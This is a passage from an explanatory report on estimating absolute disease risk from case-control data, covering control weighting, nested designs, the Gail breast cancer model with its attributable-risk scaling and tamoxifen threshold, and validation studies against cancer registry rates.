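The real weights are more uneven than those in the sex-only example. In Varese, 41 controls represent 5,765 men aged 65 to 69, a weight of 141 each. In Milan, two controls represent 57,734 women aged 40 to 44, a weight of 28,867 each. Each of those two women who smokes adds 28,867 to the estimated number of smokers in that group. One stratum, women aged 35 to 39 in Pavia, had no controls, so no weight could represent it.

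Using a sample designed for odds ratios to describe a whole population loses considerable precision. If a habit is equally common in every stratum, the 1,617 male controls estimate how common it is among all men in the area about as precisely as a simple random sample of 165 would. The 499 female controls are equivalent to a sample of about 147 women. The loss matters less for lung cancer than these figures suggest, because the largest weights belong to young people, who get few of the cancers.

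Kovalchik and colleagues also note that the risks cover only the period in which the study collected cases, about three years.

### Case-control studies inside a cohort

Investigators avoid much of the uncertainty about sampling fractions if they run the case-control study inside a cohort, a group of people they listed in advance and follow over time. They do this when a measurement, such as a test on stored blood, is too expensive to make on everyone. Each time a member falls ill, the investigators draw a few controls from the members still at risk. Because they have listed every member, they know the fraction they drew.

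Langholz and Borgan (1997), in *Estimation of Absolute Risk from Nested Case-Control Data*, showed how to estimate absolute risk when each case has its own matched controls. As Salim, Delcoigne and colleagues explain in *Comparisons of Risk Prediction Methods Using Nested Case-Control Data*, if M people are at risk when a case occurs and the investigators choose m controls, they study m + 1 of the M people, so each person studied has a weight of M/(m + 1).

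Suppose 40,000 people are at risk and the investigators choose two controls for a case, so each of the three sampled people has a weight of 40,000/3, or 13,333. If the case has three times the baseline hazard (the rate among people at the lowest-risk level of every factor) and the controls have one and two times, the relative risks add up to 6. The 40,000 people then have the same total risk as 6 × 13,333, or 80,000, people at the lowest level, and this case adds 1/80,000 to the cumulative baseline hazard. Summing these terms over ten years might give 0.004. A person with three times the baseline hazard would then have a ten-year risk of 1 − e^(−0.012), or 1.2%.

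Salim and colleagues compared this with a method that pools all participants and weights each by the inverse of their probability of ever entering the study. They simulated 500 cohorts of 50,000 people, modelled on a study of heart disease in Singapore, with two controls per case. When controls were not matched to cases, both methods gave unbiased risk estimates for up to 20 years.

When a study matches on age or sex, comparisons within a matched set can't show the effect of that factor, because everyone in the set shares it. Earlier researchers had set the effect to zero and got the wrong absolute risks. Salim and colleagues instead estimated a separate baseline hazard for each matching group, and found that matched studies could then give more precise risk estimates than unmatched ones.

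### Calibrating the weights

The weights remain uneven even when the sampling fractions are known exactly, and this reduces precision. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, reduce the loss by using information available for the whole cohort. They fit a preliminary risk model to everyone, then adjust the weights so that certain totals from this model, calculated in the subsample, match those in the full cohort. If the subsample included too many older patients, for example, the adjustment would tend to correct for it. They also scale the weights to make them less variable, correcting the intercept separately in each risk group, and choose controls whose predicted risks resemble those of the cases.

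Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,998 Taiwanese patients with precancerous lesions of the mouth, about 3.2% of whom developed oral cancer. Every patient had a pathology score from a biopsy, but the researchers hid all but 280 of the scores and tried to reproduce the full-cohort results. For the effect of the pathology score, their method was 40% more efficient than plain weighting of an ordinary case-control sample, which would have needed roughly 40% more people to match it. Most of this gain came from the choice of controls. Compared with plain weighting of the same sample, the method was only 10% more efficient, which narrows a confidence interval by about 5%.

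The gains were much larger for factors known for everyone, with up to 7.7 times the efficiency for sex. For the AUC, the combined method was up to 1.35 times as efficient. This difference is expected because the full cohort's records contain little information about a score that only 280 people have. In EAGLE, the weights already reproduce the population's age, sex and area, so calibration would need another known total, such as the number of smokers in each area.

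Zhang and colleagues warn that scaled weights may give biased coefficients if the logistic model is wrong. Plain weighting with the correct sampling fractions still approaches the answer the full cohort would give in that case.

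## The Gail model: breast cancer risk from relative risks and registry incidence

The EAGLE investigators could weight their controls because they drew them from a register of residents. Investigators without such a list can still estimate absolute risk if someone has counted the cases in a population. The best-known example is a breast cancer model that Mitchell Gail and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute published in *Projecting individualized probabilities of developing breast cancer for white females* (1989). They took relative risks from a case-control study and the overall level of risk from incidence rates. Doctors still use a revised version through the institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*, an online calculator that estimates a woman's chance of invasive breast cancer over the next five years and up to age 90.

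### The case-control study and its relative risks

The women came from the Breast Cancer Detection Demonstration Project, a national mammography screening programme in the 1970s. The *Review of non-clinical risk models to aid prevention of breast cancer* reports 2,852 white women with breast cancer and 3,146 controls. Some of the cancers were invasive and others were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

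Gail's team used four factors besides age, and gave each woman a score on each:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first period (M) | 14 or over | 12–13 | under 12 | |
| Previous breast biopsies (B) | none | one | two or more | |
| Age at first live birth (F) | under 20 | 20–24 | 25–29, or no births | 30 or over |
| Mother, sisters or daughters with breast cancer (R) | none | one | two or more | |

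They fitted a logistic model to these scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation of Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool using SAS*, translated the tool's source code into another programming language and printed its coefficients. Rounded, they are

ln(relative risk) = 0.094M + 0.529B + 0.219F + 0.958R − 0.288(A × B) − 0.191(F × R)

where A is 1 for women aged 50 or over and 0 for younger women. The reference group is women of the same age who score 0 on everything.

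The last two terms are interactions, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. A biopsy multiplies the rate by e^0.529, or 1.70, in a woman under 50, but only by 1.27 in an older woman. (Biopsies don't cause cancer. They are a sign that a doctor once found something worth investigating.) The other interaction links family history to age at first birth:

| Age at first live birth | No affected relatives | One | Two or more |
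|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1.00 | 2.61 | 6.80 |
| 20–24 | 1.24 | 2.68 | 5.78 |
| 25–29, or no births | 1.55 | 2.76 | 4.91 |
| 30 or over | 1.93 | 2.83 | 4.17 |

Among women with no affected relatives, those who had their first child at 30 or later have nearly twice the rate of those who had one before 20. With one affected relative, age at first birth makes almost no difference, and with two, the women who gave birth later have the lower rate. Few women had two affected relatives, so this reversal probably comes mostly from extending the pattern in the first two columns to the last. It would be biologically strange for late motherhood to protect only women with a strong family history.

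The code also contains the fitted intercept, −0.749. For a woman under 50 with the lowest score on every factor, this would give odds of 0.47, or a 32% chance of breast cancer. Like the 75% in the earlier example, that figure reflects how many cases and controls the investigators recruited. The absolute risk calculation therefore replaces the intercept with an incidence rate.

### Scaling the population's rate down to a baseline

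Registry rates average over women with and without risk factors, whereas the relative risks compare a woman with the lowest-risk group. Multiplying a registry rate by a relative risk would count the risk factors twice, because the rate already includes the extra cancers among women who have them.

The rate that belongs with the relative risks is the baseline hazard. Gail's team calculated it as Miettinen had calculated the rate for non-smokers, from the attributable risk (AR):

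baseline hazard = population rate × (1 − AR)

In the tool, 1 − AR is 0.5788 for white women, so the baseline hazard is about 58% of the average rate. The average woman therefore has 1/0.5788, or 1.73, times the baseline hazard.

In the Gail model, the attributable risk is only a scaling factor, and it works whether or not the risk factors cause breast cancer. Despite its name, an attributable risk of 42% does not mean that removing factors such as biopsies and family history would prevent 42% of breast cancers.

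### Bruzzi's formula

To calculate the attributable risk, Gail's team needed to know how women's risk factors were distributed. They could get the necessary information from the cases alone, using a formula that Bruzzi and colleagues had published in 1985.

Suppose a share pⱼ of the population is at level j of the risk factors, where the rate is rⱼ times the baseline hazard h. The population's rate is then h × Σpₖrₖ, the baseline hazard times the average relative risk. Dividing the baseline hazard by the population's rate gives

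1 − AR = 1/Σpₖrₖ

This still requires the population shares. But level j produces cases in proportion to both its size and its relative risk, so its share of all cases is

qⱼ = pⱼrⱼ/Σpₖrₖ

Divide both sides by rⱼ and the right-hand side becomes pⱼ/Σpₖrₖ. Now add up over all levels. The population shares pⱼ add up to 1, which leaves 1/Σpₖrₖ, the quantity wanted. Therefore

AR = 1 − Σ(qⱼ/rⱼ)

Investigators can average 1/r over the cases. A case with a relative risk of 4 counts as a quarter, because women at that level would have had a quarter as many cancers at the baseline hazard. Investigators still need the controls to estimate the relative risks, but the controls don't have to represent the population's mix of risk factors, which is convenient when they have been matched to the cases.

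In the example from the beginning of the report, 60% of the cases had the exposure and the odds ratio was 6:

AR = 1 − (0.6/6 + 0.4/1) = 0.5

The baseline hazard is half the average rate, so exposed people have 6 × 0.5 = 3 times the average rate. With a base rate of 0.01%, the risk is 0.03% for exposed people and 0.005% for unexposed people, the same as with Bayes' rule. With a base rate of 1%, the risk for exposed people is 3.0% instead of the 2.9% from Bayes' rule, because the odds ratio slightly exceeds the relative risk.

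With only two levels, Bruzzi's formula reduces to the one Miettinen used for smoking and bladder cancer. The general version handles any number of factors at once, including the four scores in the Gail model, which produce 108 combinations at each age.

The formula requires the cases in the study to be representative of cases in the population. Suppose the odds ratio of 6 is right, but 70% of the cases in the study had the exposure, compared with 60% of cases in the population. The attributable risk is then estimated as 0.58 instead of 0.5, so the baseline hazard is too low by a sixth. The model would predict a sixth too few cases overall, even if the registry rate were exactly right.

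### The absolute-risk integral

A woman can get breast cancer at 52 only if she reaches 52 alive and without having had it. Her absolute risk between ages a and b therefore adds up her rate at each age, multiplied by the probability that she is still at risk:

risk = ∫ₐᵇ h₁(t) r(t) S(t) dt

S(t) = exp{−∫ₐᵗ [h₁(u) r(u) + h₂(u)] du}

Here h₁(t) is the baseline hazard at age t and r(t) is the woman's relative risk, so h₁(t) r(t) is her own rate of breast cancer. The rate of death from other causes is h₂(t), and S(t) is the probability that neither event has happened between age a and age t. S(t) has the same form as the earlier conversion of a rate into a risk, except that it includes two rates, because women can leave the group through either event.

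Without h₂, the integral gives what epidemiologists call the pure risk, the chance of breast cancer if nobody died of anything else. Gail (2013), in *Using Risk Models for Breast Cancer Prevention*, illustrates the difference with 1,000 women aged 60:

| Age at start of interval | Women at risk | New breast cancers | Deaths from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 17 | 44 |
| 65 | 939 | 20 | 63 |
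| 70 | 856 | 22 | 89 |

By age 75, 59 of the 1,000 women have had breast cancer, an absolute risk of 5.9%. The pure risk is higher, at 1 − (983/1,000)(919/939)(834/856) = 6.3%, because it treats the women who died as though they could still have got cancer.

The model gives all women of the same age the same hazard of death from other causes, h₂. Brentnall and Cuzick (2019), in *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation*, consider this reasonable for breast cancer, which is not strongly linked to other causes of death. They see it as more of a problem for lung cancer, since smoking also causes fatal heart disease.

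Since registries usually publish rates for five-year age bands, Gail's team treated the rates as constant within each band. The integral then has an exact solution:

risk in a band = S × [h₁r/(h₁r + h₂)] × {1 − e^[−5(h₁r + h₂)]}

S is the probability that the woman enters the band alive and free of breast cancer. The term in braces is the probability that she gets breast cancer or dies of something else during the five years. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that cancer comes first, given that one of the two happens. For a longer period, the calculation adds up the probabilities for each band, reducing S each time.

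### A woman of 40 whose mother had breast cancer

One example is a white woman aged 40 who had her first period at 12 and her first child at 25. She has had no biopsies, and her mother had breast cancer. Her age at first period contributes a factor of 1.10. Her mother's cancer and her age at first birth together contribute a factor of 2.76, from the table above. Her relative risk is the product of these two factors, which is about 3.03 when calculated from their unrounded values.

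The tool's rate for women aged 40 to 44 is 126.5 breast cancers per 100,000 a year. Multiplying by 0.5788 gives a baseline hazard of 73.2, and multiplying that by 3.03 gives this woman a rate of 222. Women of her age die of other causes at a rate of 130.7 per 100,000 a year. The two rates add up to about 352, so the probability that one of the events happens within five years is

1 − e^(−5 × 0.00352) = 1.75%

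Breast cancer accounts for 222/352, or 63%, of that probability, so her five-year risk is 1.1%. A rougher calculation gives almost the same answer. The average five-year risk at her age is 5 × 126.5 per 100,000, or 0.63%, and 0.63% × 0.58 × 3.03 is also 1.1%. Without the factor of 0.58, which adjusts for attributable risk, the estimate would be 1.9%.

Deaths from other causes hardly affect the five-year figure, but they matter a great deal over a lifetime:

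| By age | Her risk of breast cancer | If nobody died of other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 60 | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 70 | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| 80 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 90 | 18.8% | 24.8% |

These figures assume that her risk factors stay the same. If she had a biopsy at 47 or her sister developed breast cancer, a doctor would have to recalculate. The figures also assume that the 1980s rates the tool uses for white women will apply for the next fifty years.

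Unlike relative risks, which compare women of the same age, absolute risks can be compared across ages. In his lecture, Gail describes a 40-year-old whose mother and sister both had breast cancer. Her five-year risk is 1.8%, three times the 0.6% risk of a 50-year-old with no risk factors. A screening guideline based only on age would offer a mammogram to the 50-year-old instead of the 40-year-old, despite the younger woman's higher risk. By the model's estimates, 74% of white American women in their forties had a risk at least as high as that 50-year-old's.

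### Which attributable risk?

Published descriptions of the model differ on the attributable risk. Gao, Machin and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing risk of breast cancer in an ethnically South-East Asia population*, give 0.4771 for women under 50 and 0.4736 for older women. The tool's code uses 0.4212 for both age groups. With their figures, the baseline hazard would be about 10% lower, and the 40-year-old's five-year risk would be 1.0% instead of 1.1%.

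An example from Li and colleagues shows that the tool uses an attributable risk of 0.4212 rather than 0.4736. Their program gives a three-year risk of 1.41% for a 55-year-old white woman who had her first period at 12 and has no children, no biopsies and one affected relative. Her relative risk is 3.03, the same as the 40-year-old's, because the model groups women without children with those who first gave birth at 25 to 29. The rates at her age are 272.1 per 100,000 for breast cancer and 585.2 per 100,000 for death from other causes. With these figures, an attributable risk of 0.4212 gives 1.41%, whereas 0.4736 gives 1.28%.

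The higher attributable risks come from the screening programme. A lower value for the general population would make sense if women who volunteered for screening were more likely to have an affected relative or a past biopsy. The programme's patients would then have higher relative risks than patients elsewhere, and Bruzzi's formula would give a higher attributable risk for the programme.

Another way to avoid the problem is to divide each woman's relative risk by the average relative risk in a sample of the population, which is the same correction in another form.

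### From the screening programme's rates to registry rates

For the original model, later called model 1, Gail's team took the incidence rates from the screening programme itself rather than from a cancer registry. These rates included in situ cancers. Regular mammograms find many cancers earlier than they would otherwise be found, and some that might never have been found. The team therefore advised that the projections were probably most reliable for women who planned to be examined about once a year.

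A prevention trial then required predictions of invasive cancer alone. Model 2 keeps the relative risks from the 1989 study but uses 1983 to 1987 rates of invasive breast cancer from the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme (SEER), a group of US cancer registries. In *Validation studies for models projecting the risk* (1999), Joseph Costantino and colleagues tested each model on the cancers it was meant to predict, and found E/O ratios of 0.84 for model 1 and 1.03 for model 2.

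The change noticeably affected individual women's risk estimates. Gail's lecture gives the example of a 40-year-old woman whose mother had breast cancer, and who has no children, has had no biopsies and had her first period at 14. Her relative risk is 2.76. The 1989 model puts her risk of breast cancer by age 70 at 11.6%, compared with 10.7% using the rates and attributable risk in the tool.

One of the main attractions of the method is that researchers can change the population or the definition of the disease without recruiting new cases and controls. This revision assumes, however, that the relative risks stay the same after those changes. The 1989 study estimated them from invasive and in situ cancers together, in women who attended screening, and model 2 applies them to invasive cancers in women generally.

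### How 1.67% became a threshold

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the effect of oestrogen on breast tissue, could prevent breast cancer in healthy women. Such a trial needs enough cancers to show a difference between the groups. For 100 cancers to be expected in five years, the placebo group would need about 16,000 women with the average risk for age 40, but only 6,000 with a five-year risk of 1.67%.

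The trial admitted women of 60 and over because of their age. Most participants aged 35 to 59 qualified because their five-year risk under the model was at least 1.66%, roughly the average for a woman of 60. The SEER rate at ages 60 to 64 is 334.8 per 100,000 a year, which amounts to 1.67% over five years. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved tamoxifen for prevention in 1998, it defined high risk as a five-year risk of at least 1.67%.

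So the threshold began as a way of recruiting younger women with the risk of an average 60-year-old. It did not come from a calculation of when tamoxifen does more good than harm, and that calculation gives different answers at different ages. Gail's lecture shows the expected effects over five years in 10,000 white women aged 40 who have a uterus and a 2% risk of invasive breast cancer:

| Event | Expected without tamoxifen | Change with tamoxifen |
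|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 200 | −97 |
| Hip fracture | 2 | −1 |
| Endometrial cancer | 10 | +16 |
| Stroke | 22 | +13 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 7 | +15 |
| In situ breast cancer | 106 | −53 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 24 | +15 |

Tamoxifen prevents 54 more life-threatening events (the first five rows) than it causes, and 38 more of the less serious ones. Counting each less serious event as half an event gives a net benefit of 73. White women in their fifties with the same 2% risk of breast cancer have a net harm of 75, mainly because strokes, clots and endometrial cancer are more common at that age. At a 4% risk they have a net benefit of 38, so by linear interpolation they would break even at about 3.3%. Extrapolating linearly to a 1.67% risk gives a net benefit of about 53 for women in their forties and a net harm of about 94 for women in their fifties.

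Pfeiffer (2024), in *Absolute Risk*, sets out a simpler version that counts only life-threatening events. In 100,000 women aged 50 to 59, tamoxifen would raise the number of fractures, endometrial cancers, strokes and pulmonary embolisms from 343.0 to 707.7 a year, an increase of 364.7. It prevents 49% of invasive breast cancers. The benefit therefore exceeds the harm only if the breast cancer rate is above 364.7/0.49, or 744 per 100,000 a year, which is a five-year risk of about 3.7%.

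Gail estimates that only about 1% of women in their fifties have a risk that high. Giving tamoxifen only to these women would reduce the expected number of life-threatening events in the whole age group from 589.6 to 588.2 per 100,000 a year. The lecture concludes that no single threshold, such as 1.67%, suits all women.

### Confidence intervals and what they leave out

The relative risks and the attributable risk are estimated from a sample of women, so a different sample would have given a different prediction. The usual way to calculate this uncertainty is to work out how much the predicted risk would change if each estimate changed slightly, then combine these changes with the variances and covariances of the estimates. Bénichou and Gail derived variances for absolute risks and found in simulations that the resulting confidence intervals were reliable in samples of practical size.

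The covariances matter because errors in the relative risks and the attributable risk partly cancel. If a study overestimates a relative risk, it also tends to overestimate the attributable risk, which lowers the baseline hazard. In the example with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, the odds ratio of 6 has a 95% interval of 4.9 to 7.3. Treating the attributable risk as exactly 0.5 gives exposed people a rate 2.5 to 3.7 times the average. Allowing for how the two estimates vary together narrows this range to 2.6 to 3.4.

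Researchers often treat the registry rates as exact. *Breast cancer risk prediction and individualised screening based on common genetic variation* (Darabi, Czene and colleagues, 2012) did so with Swedish rates. This does little harm when a registry has recorded thousands of cases, because a rate based on 5,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.4% from chance alone. Treating the rates as exact would be a poor assumption for Miettinen's bladder cancer data, in which the rate for men in their early fifties was based on 35 cases and had a standard error of 17%.

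The confidence interval does not account for errors unrelated to sample size, which can be much larger than sampling error. The registry may cover a different population, incidence may have changed since the registry collected its data, the logistic model may have the wrong form, or women may misremember their own histories.

In Gail's lecture, a 40-year-old woman with one biopsy, no children, no affected relatives and a first period at 12 has an estimated ten-year risk of 3.6% (95% interval 3.0% to 4.3%). With the tool's rates and coefficients, her estimated risk is 2.6%, which is below that interval. The higher figure probably comes from model 1, whose rates included in situ cancers and came from women having regular mammograms. If so, changing the source of the incidence rates and the definition of the disease changed the estimate by more than the likely effect of sampling error in the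 case-control study.

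## Testing the predictions: registry rates that did and did not fit

Researchers test a model like Gail's by adding up the predicted risks of the women in a cohort to get the expected number of cancers, E, and comparing it with the number observed, O. Chance alone can move the ratio E/O by a factor of about e^(±1.96/√O), which is about 20% either way with 100 observed cancers and 6% with 1,000.

The 1999 validation by Costantino and colleagues used the placebo arm of the tamoxifen trial, which included 5,969 white women aged 35 or over who had a mammogram every year. Follow-up averaged four years. Model 2, the version with registry rates, had an E/O of 1.03, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.21. The width of the interval implies only about 150 cancers, and the model could have been predicting 12% too few or 21% too many. By age, the ratios were 0.93 for women under 50, 1.13 for women in their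 fifties and 1.05 for older women, none clearly different from 1.

Model 1, which took its incidence rates from the screening programme, did worse. Its E/O among women aged 60 and over was 0.66 (0.52 to 0.86). Both models use the same relative risks, so the most likely cause is the programme's rates, which were about twenty years old by then.

The trial's participants were also unusual in that most of those under 60 had joined because their predicted risk was high. In *Validation of the Gail et al. model of breast cancer risk prediction*, Rockhill and colleagues (2001) tested model 2 on a larger and more ordinary group of women. These were 82,109 participants in the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort of American nurses who have filled in questionnaires since 1976. Over five years 1,354 of the women developed invasive breast cancer, and the E/O was 0.94. It was 0.86 among women below the 1.67%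 threshold for tamoxifen and 1.04 among those above it. These ratios imply that slightly more than half of the cancers occurred in women below the threshold.

### Good totals and poor ranking

Concordance, the AUC adapted to follow-up data, was only 0.58 in the nurses. A model can rank people this poorly and still have an E/O close to 1.

Suppose a model ignored every risk factor and gave all 82,109 nurses the same five-year risk of 1.65%. It would predict 1,354 cancers, exactly the number observed, so its E/O ratio would be better than that of Gail's model. But its concordance would be 0.5, because it does not distinguish between women who develop cancer and those who do not.

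The Gail model does only slightly better than that. If predicted risks follow a log-normal distribution and are correct on average at every level, a concordance of 0.58 means that the tenth of women with the highest predictions get about 16% of the cancers, and the half with the lowest get 39%. Among the nurses, the top tenth would be some 8,200 women, of whom about 2.6% would develop breast cancer within five years.

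The external rate controls the predicted total. Among women of the same age, the ranking depends only on the relative risks, but registry rates also affect the ranking of women of different ages because they rise steeply with age. In *Breast cancer risk prediction with a modified BOADICEA model in Danish women* (2025), Novitski, Jacobsen and colleagues tested a newer model on 49,494 blood donors with a median age of 37. Its five-year AUC was 0.80 among all the women and 0.61 among those aged 50 to 69. Much of the higher figure comes from the fact that a woman of 60 is more likely to get breast cancer than a woman of 20, which a table of registry rates already shows. Comparing two models' AUCs makes little sense unless the women they were tested on had a similar spread of ages.

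Predictions can also match the total number of cases while being wrong for subgroups, because the errors cancel. In *Risk Prediction for Breast, Endometrial, and Ovarian Cancer in White Women*, Pfeiffer, Park and colleagues (2013) ran the National Cancer Institute's version of the Gail model on 57,906 nurses from the same cohort, followed from 1990 to 2004. It predicted 2,947 breast cancers, and 2,934 occurred. But the E/O was 0.94 for women with no affected mother, sister or daughter, 1.30 for women with one and 1.78 for women with two. The predictions were much too high for women with a family history, who have the most reason to use the calculator.

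### Incidence after 1987

Model 2 uses incidence rates from 1983 to 1987, and breast cancer became more common in the United States after that. Ravdin, Cronin and colleagues (2007) report in *The Decrease in Breast-Cancer Incidence in 2003 in the United States* that incidence rose by about 0.5% a year in the 1990s, mostly among women aged 50 and over. In the tool's data, the SEER rate at ages 60 to 64 was 335 per 100,000 a year. Pfeiffer and colleagues give 410 for 1992 to 2006, which is 22% higher, although they used more registries and left out Hispanic women.

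*Effect of changing breast cancer incidence rates on the calibration of the Gail model* (Schonfeld, Pee and colleagues, 2010) measured how changing incidence rates affected the model's predictions for white postmenopausal women in two cohorts. NIH-AARP recruited people aged 50 to 71 by post in eight states, and PLCO was a trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. Schonfeld and colleagues first ran the existing model, then replaced its registry rates with those for 1995 to 2003 and left the relative risks unchanged.

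| Cohort | Period | E/O with 1983–1987 rates | E/O with 1995–2003 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-AARP | 1995–2003 | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 1.03 (1.00–1.05) |
| PLCO | 1993–2006 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 1.01 (0.97–1.06) |

The newer rates raised the predictions by 17% or 18%, almost exactly enough to make up the shortfall, which is strong evidence that the outdated rates had caused it. The newer rates also moved the predicted five-year risk from below 1.66% to above it for 13% to 14% of the women aged 50 to 55, so their eligibility for tamoxifen depended on which years of registry data their doctor's software used.

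Ravdin and colleagues found that breast cancer incidence then fell by 6.7% between 2002 and 2003. Between 2001 and 2004 it fell by 11.8% among women aged 50 to 69 and hardly changed among women under 50. In July 2002 a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, had reported that combined hormone therapy for the menopause increased the risk of breast cancer. Prescriptions for the two main brands fell from 61 million in 2001 to 21 million in 2004. The fall in incidence was nearly all in tumours with oestrogen receptors. This suggests that hormones were the cause rather than fewer mammograms, which could have produced a similar drop. Ravdin and colleagues thought a direct effect of stopping the therapy was the best explanation, but they did not rule out some contribution from screening.

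As a result, the old model, with its 1983–1987 rates, was well calibrated again when Schonfeld and colleagues restricted the PLCO analysis to 2003–2006. This is roughly as expected, since a 12% drop in cancers raises an E/O of 0.86 to 0.98. By the same arithmetic, the updated version would have predicted about 15% too many cancers. So the most recent published rates are not always the best, and a validation that ended in 2002 was a poor guide to calibration in 2004.

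The Gail model can't account for such a change because it doesn't include hormone therapy. Pfeiffer and colleagues' breast cancer model does, but only as whether a woman has ever taken hormones and, for the combined kind, for how long. Her predicted risk therefore stays the same when she stops, and this model too would have needed new registry data.

### Endometrial cancer and women without a uterus

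A registry rate can be up to date and still be wrong for estimating absolute risk. Endometrial cancer starts in the lining of the uterus, so a woman who has had a hysterectomy, an operation to remove the uterus, can't get it. But the registry divides the number of cancers by the number of all women in the population, including the many in the United States who have had the operation. The resulting rate is too low for women who still have a uterus.

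Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore divided each SEER rate by the share of women who still had a uterus, which they took from a national telephone survey covering the same areas.

| Age | Registry rate per 100,000 a year | Share of women with a uterus (implied) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 50.5 | 66% | 76.2 |
| 55–59 | 77.5 | 61% | 127.6 |
| 60–64 | 97.4 | 56% | 174.7 |
| 65–69 | 106.5 | 55% | 193.7 |
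| 70–74 | 109.0 | 55% | 200.0 |

For a 60-year-old woman with a uterus and average risk factors, the corrected rate gives a five-year risk of about 0.87%, compared with 0.49% from the uncorrected rate. Both calculations use the same cancer count and relative risks.

The size of the correction depends on the country and the decade. In Finland, where hysterectomy was less common, Luoto, Raitanen and colleagues found a corrected rate 29% higher than the published one (*Effect of hysterectomy on incidence trends of endometrial and cervical cancer*, 2004). They also concluded that the apparent levelling off of endometrial cancer there was an artefact of the growing number of women without a uterus. *The End of the Hysterectomy Epidemic and Endometrial Cancer Incidence* (2016) makes the same point about American trends, since the frequency of hysterectomy has changed there too. A projection from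 uncorrected rates could be wrong even if the underlying risk stayed constant.

The relative risks in Pfeiffer and colleagues' model came from the NIH-AARP and PLCO cohorts, not from a case-control study, so the model tests only one step of the method described so far, attaching relative risks to an external rate. With an attributable risk of 0.81, the baseline hazard at ages 60 to 64 is only 33 per 100,000 a year. The attributable risk is so high partly because body weight has a strong effect. Among women who don't take hormones, each step up through five weight categories multiplies the rate by 1.72, so the heaviest women have nearly nine times the rate of the lightest. Another reason is that smokers get less endometrial cancer, so "current smoker" is the lowest-risk level.

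When tested on 37,241 nurses with a uterus, the model predicted about 640 endometrial cancers, but 532 occurred, an expected-to-observed ratio (E/O) of 1.20 (1.11 to 1.30). The AUC was 0.68, higher than for any of the breast cancer models in women of similar ages.

Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute the excess to the nurses' low incidence. Between ages 50 and 74, the nurses had 42 endometrial cancers per 100,000 woman-years, compared with 78 in the registries (both figures count women without a uterus). The registry rate was 85% higher, so it is odd that the model overpredicted by only 20%. This may be partly because the analysis excluded 10,743 women who lost their uterus during follow-up or whose status was unknown. Most had presumably been at risk until the operation, so including them would have added to the expected cancers and hardly at all to the observed ones. The ratio of expected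 to observed cancers may well have then exceeded 1.20.

The model also underestimated the relative risk from long-term use of menopausal hormones. Among women who had taken them for ten years or more, it predicted 21 cancers, but 42 occurred. Each step up in duration of use multiplied the rate by 1.15 in the model but by 2.43 among the nurses. Changing the registry rate could not have fixed this, because raising it enough for the long-term users would have made the predictions for everyone else far too high.

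Shi, Kraft and colleagues (2023), in *Risk prediction models for endometrial cancer*, tested the whole method, including the case-control part. They pooled 19 case-control studies with 6,665 cases and 9,062 controls, and combined the odds ratios with external incidence rates. To find the baseline hazard, they calculated the average relative risk in the population from a national health survey.

The model was well calibrated in PLCO, with an E/O of 1.04, and in a cohort of younger nurses, with 1.09, but its E/O in the original Nurses' Health Study was 0.55 (0.51 to 0.59). The relative risks fitted about equally well in all three cohorts, so Shi and colleagues suspect that the error came from the survey used to estimate the average relative risk. Follow-up of the older nurses typically began in 1986, but the earliest survey with all the necessary questions dated from 1999–2000. If American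 women had acquired more risk factors in the meantime, the survey would overestimate the average relative risk, and dividing by it would make the baseline hazard too low.

This is plausible, but it could be the whole explanation only if the survey's average were too high by a factor of 1.8, which is a lot for thirteen years. The result is also surprising because these nurses had a lower incidence than the country as a whole, which should have pushed the E/O above 1. A registry rate not corrected for hysterectomy would produce an error of about this size (97/175 is 0.56), but PLCO should then show the same failure.

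Shi and colleagues also report that the Pfeiffer model had an E/O of 2.4 in a large European cohort, whose investigators attributed the discrepancy to differences between the two continents. Forder, Ardasheva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 endometrial cancer models in *Models for predicting risk of endometrial cancer* and found that only five had been assessed for calibration.

### Six breast cancer models over 15 years

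Most validations follow women for five or ten years, but Li, Milne and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Evaluation over 15 Years of Six Breast Cancer Risk Models*, followed 7,608 Melbourne women for 15. The women were 50 to 65 at the start, and 351 of them developed breast cancer in that time. Three of the models were BCRAT (the Gail model) and IBIS and BOADICEA, which use a more detailed family history than BCRAT. The other three were BRCAPRO, which estimates the probability that a woman carries a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant, a combination of BRCAPRO and BCRAT, and iCARE-lit, which uses relative risks from the published literature.

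| Model | E/O at 5 years | E/O at 15 years | No family history, 15 years | Family history, 15 years | Concordance, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOADICEA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| IBIS | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| BCRAT (Gail) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| iCARE-lit | 1.46 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| BRCAPRO | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| BRCAPRO-BCRAT | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

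BRCAPRO predicted the total number of cancers over five years to within 3%, but it ranked the women by risk barely better than chance. It seems to give family history too little weight, since it predicted too many cancers in women without affected relatives and too few in women with them. That makes sense because the model attributes inherited risk to two genes, when many others contribute.

iCARE-lit's 15-year prediction was close to the observed total only because two errors nearly cancelled. The model predicted 182 cancers in the first five years, when 124 occurred. Subtracting these from the 15-year totals leaves 158 expected and 227 observed over the following ten years, an E/O of 0.70. A woman using the model to decide whether to take a drug for the next five years would, on average, have been given a risk about 47% too high.

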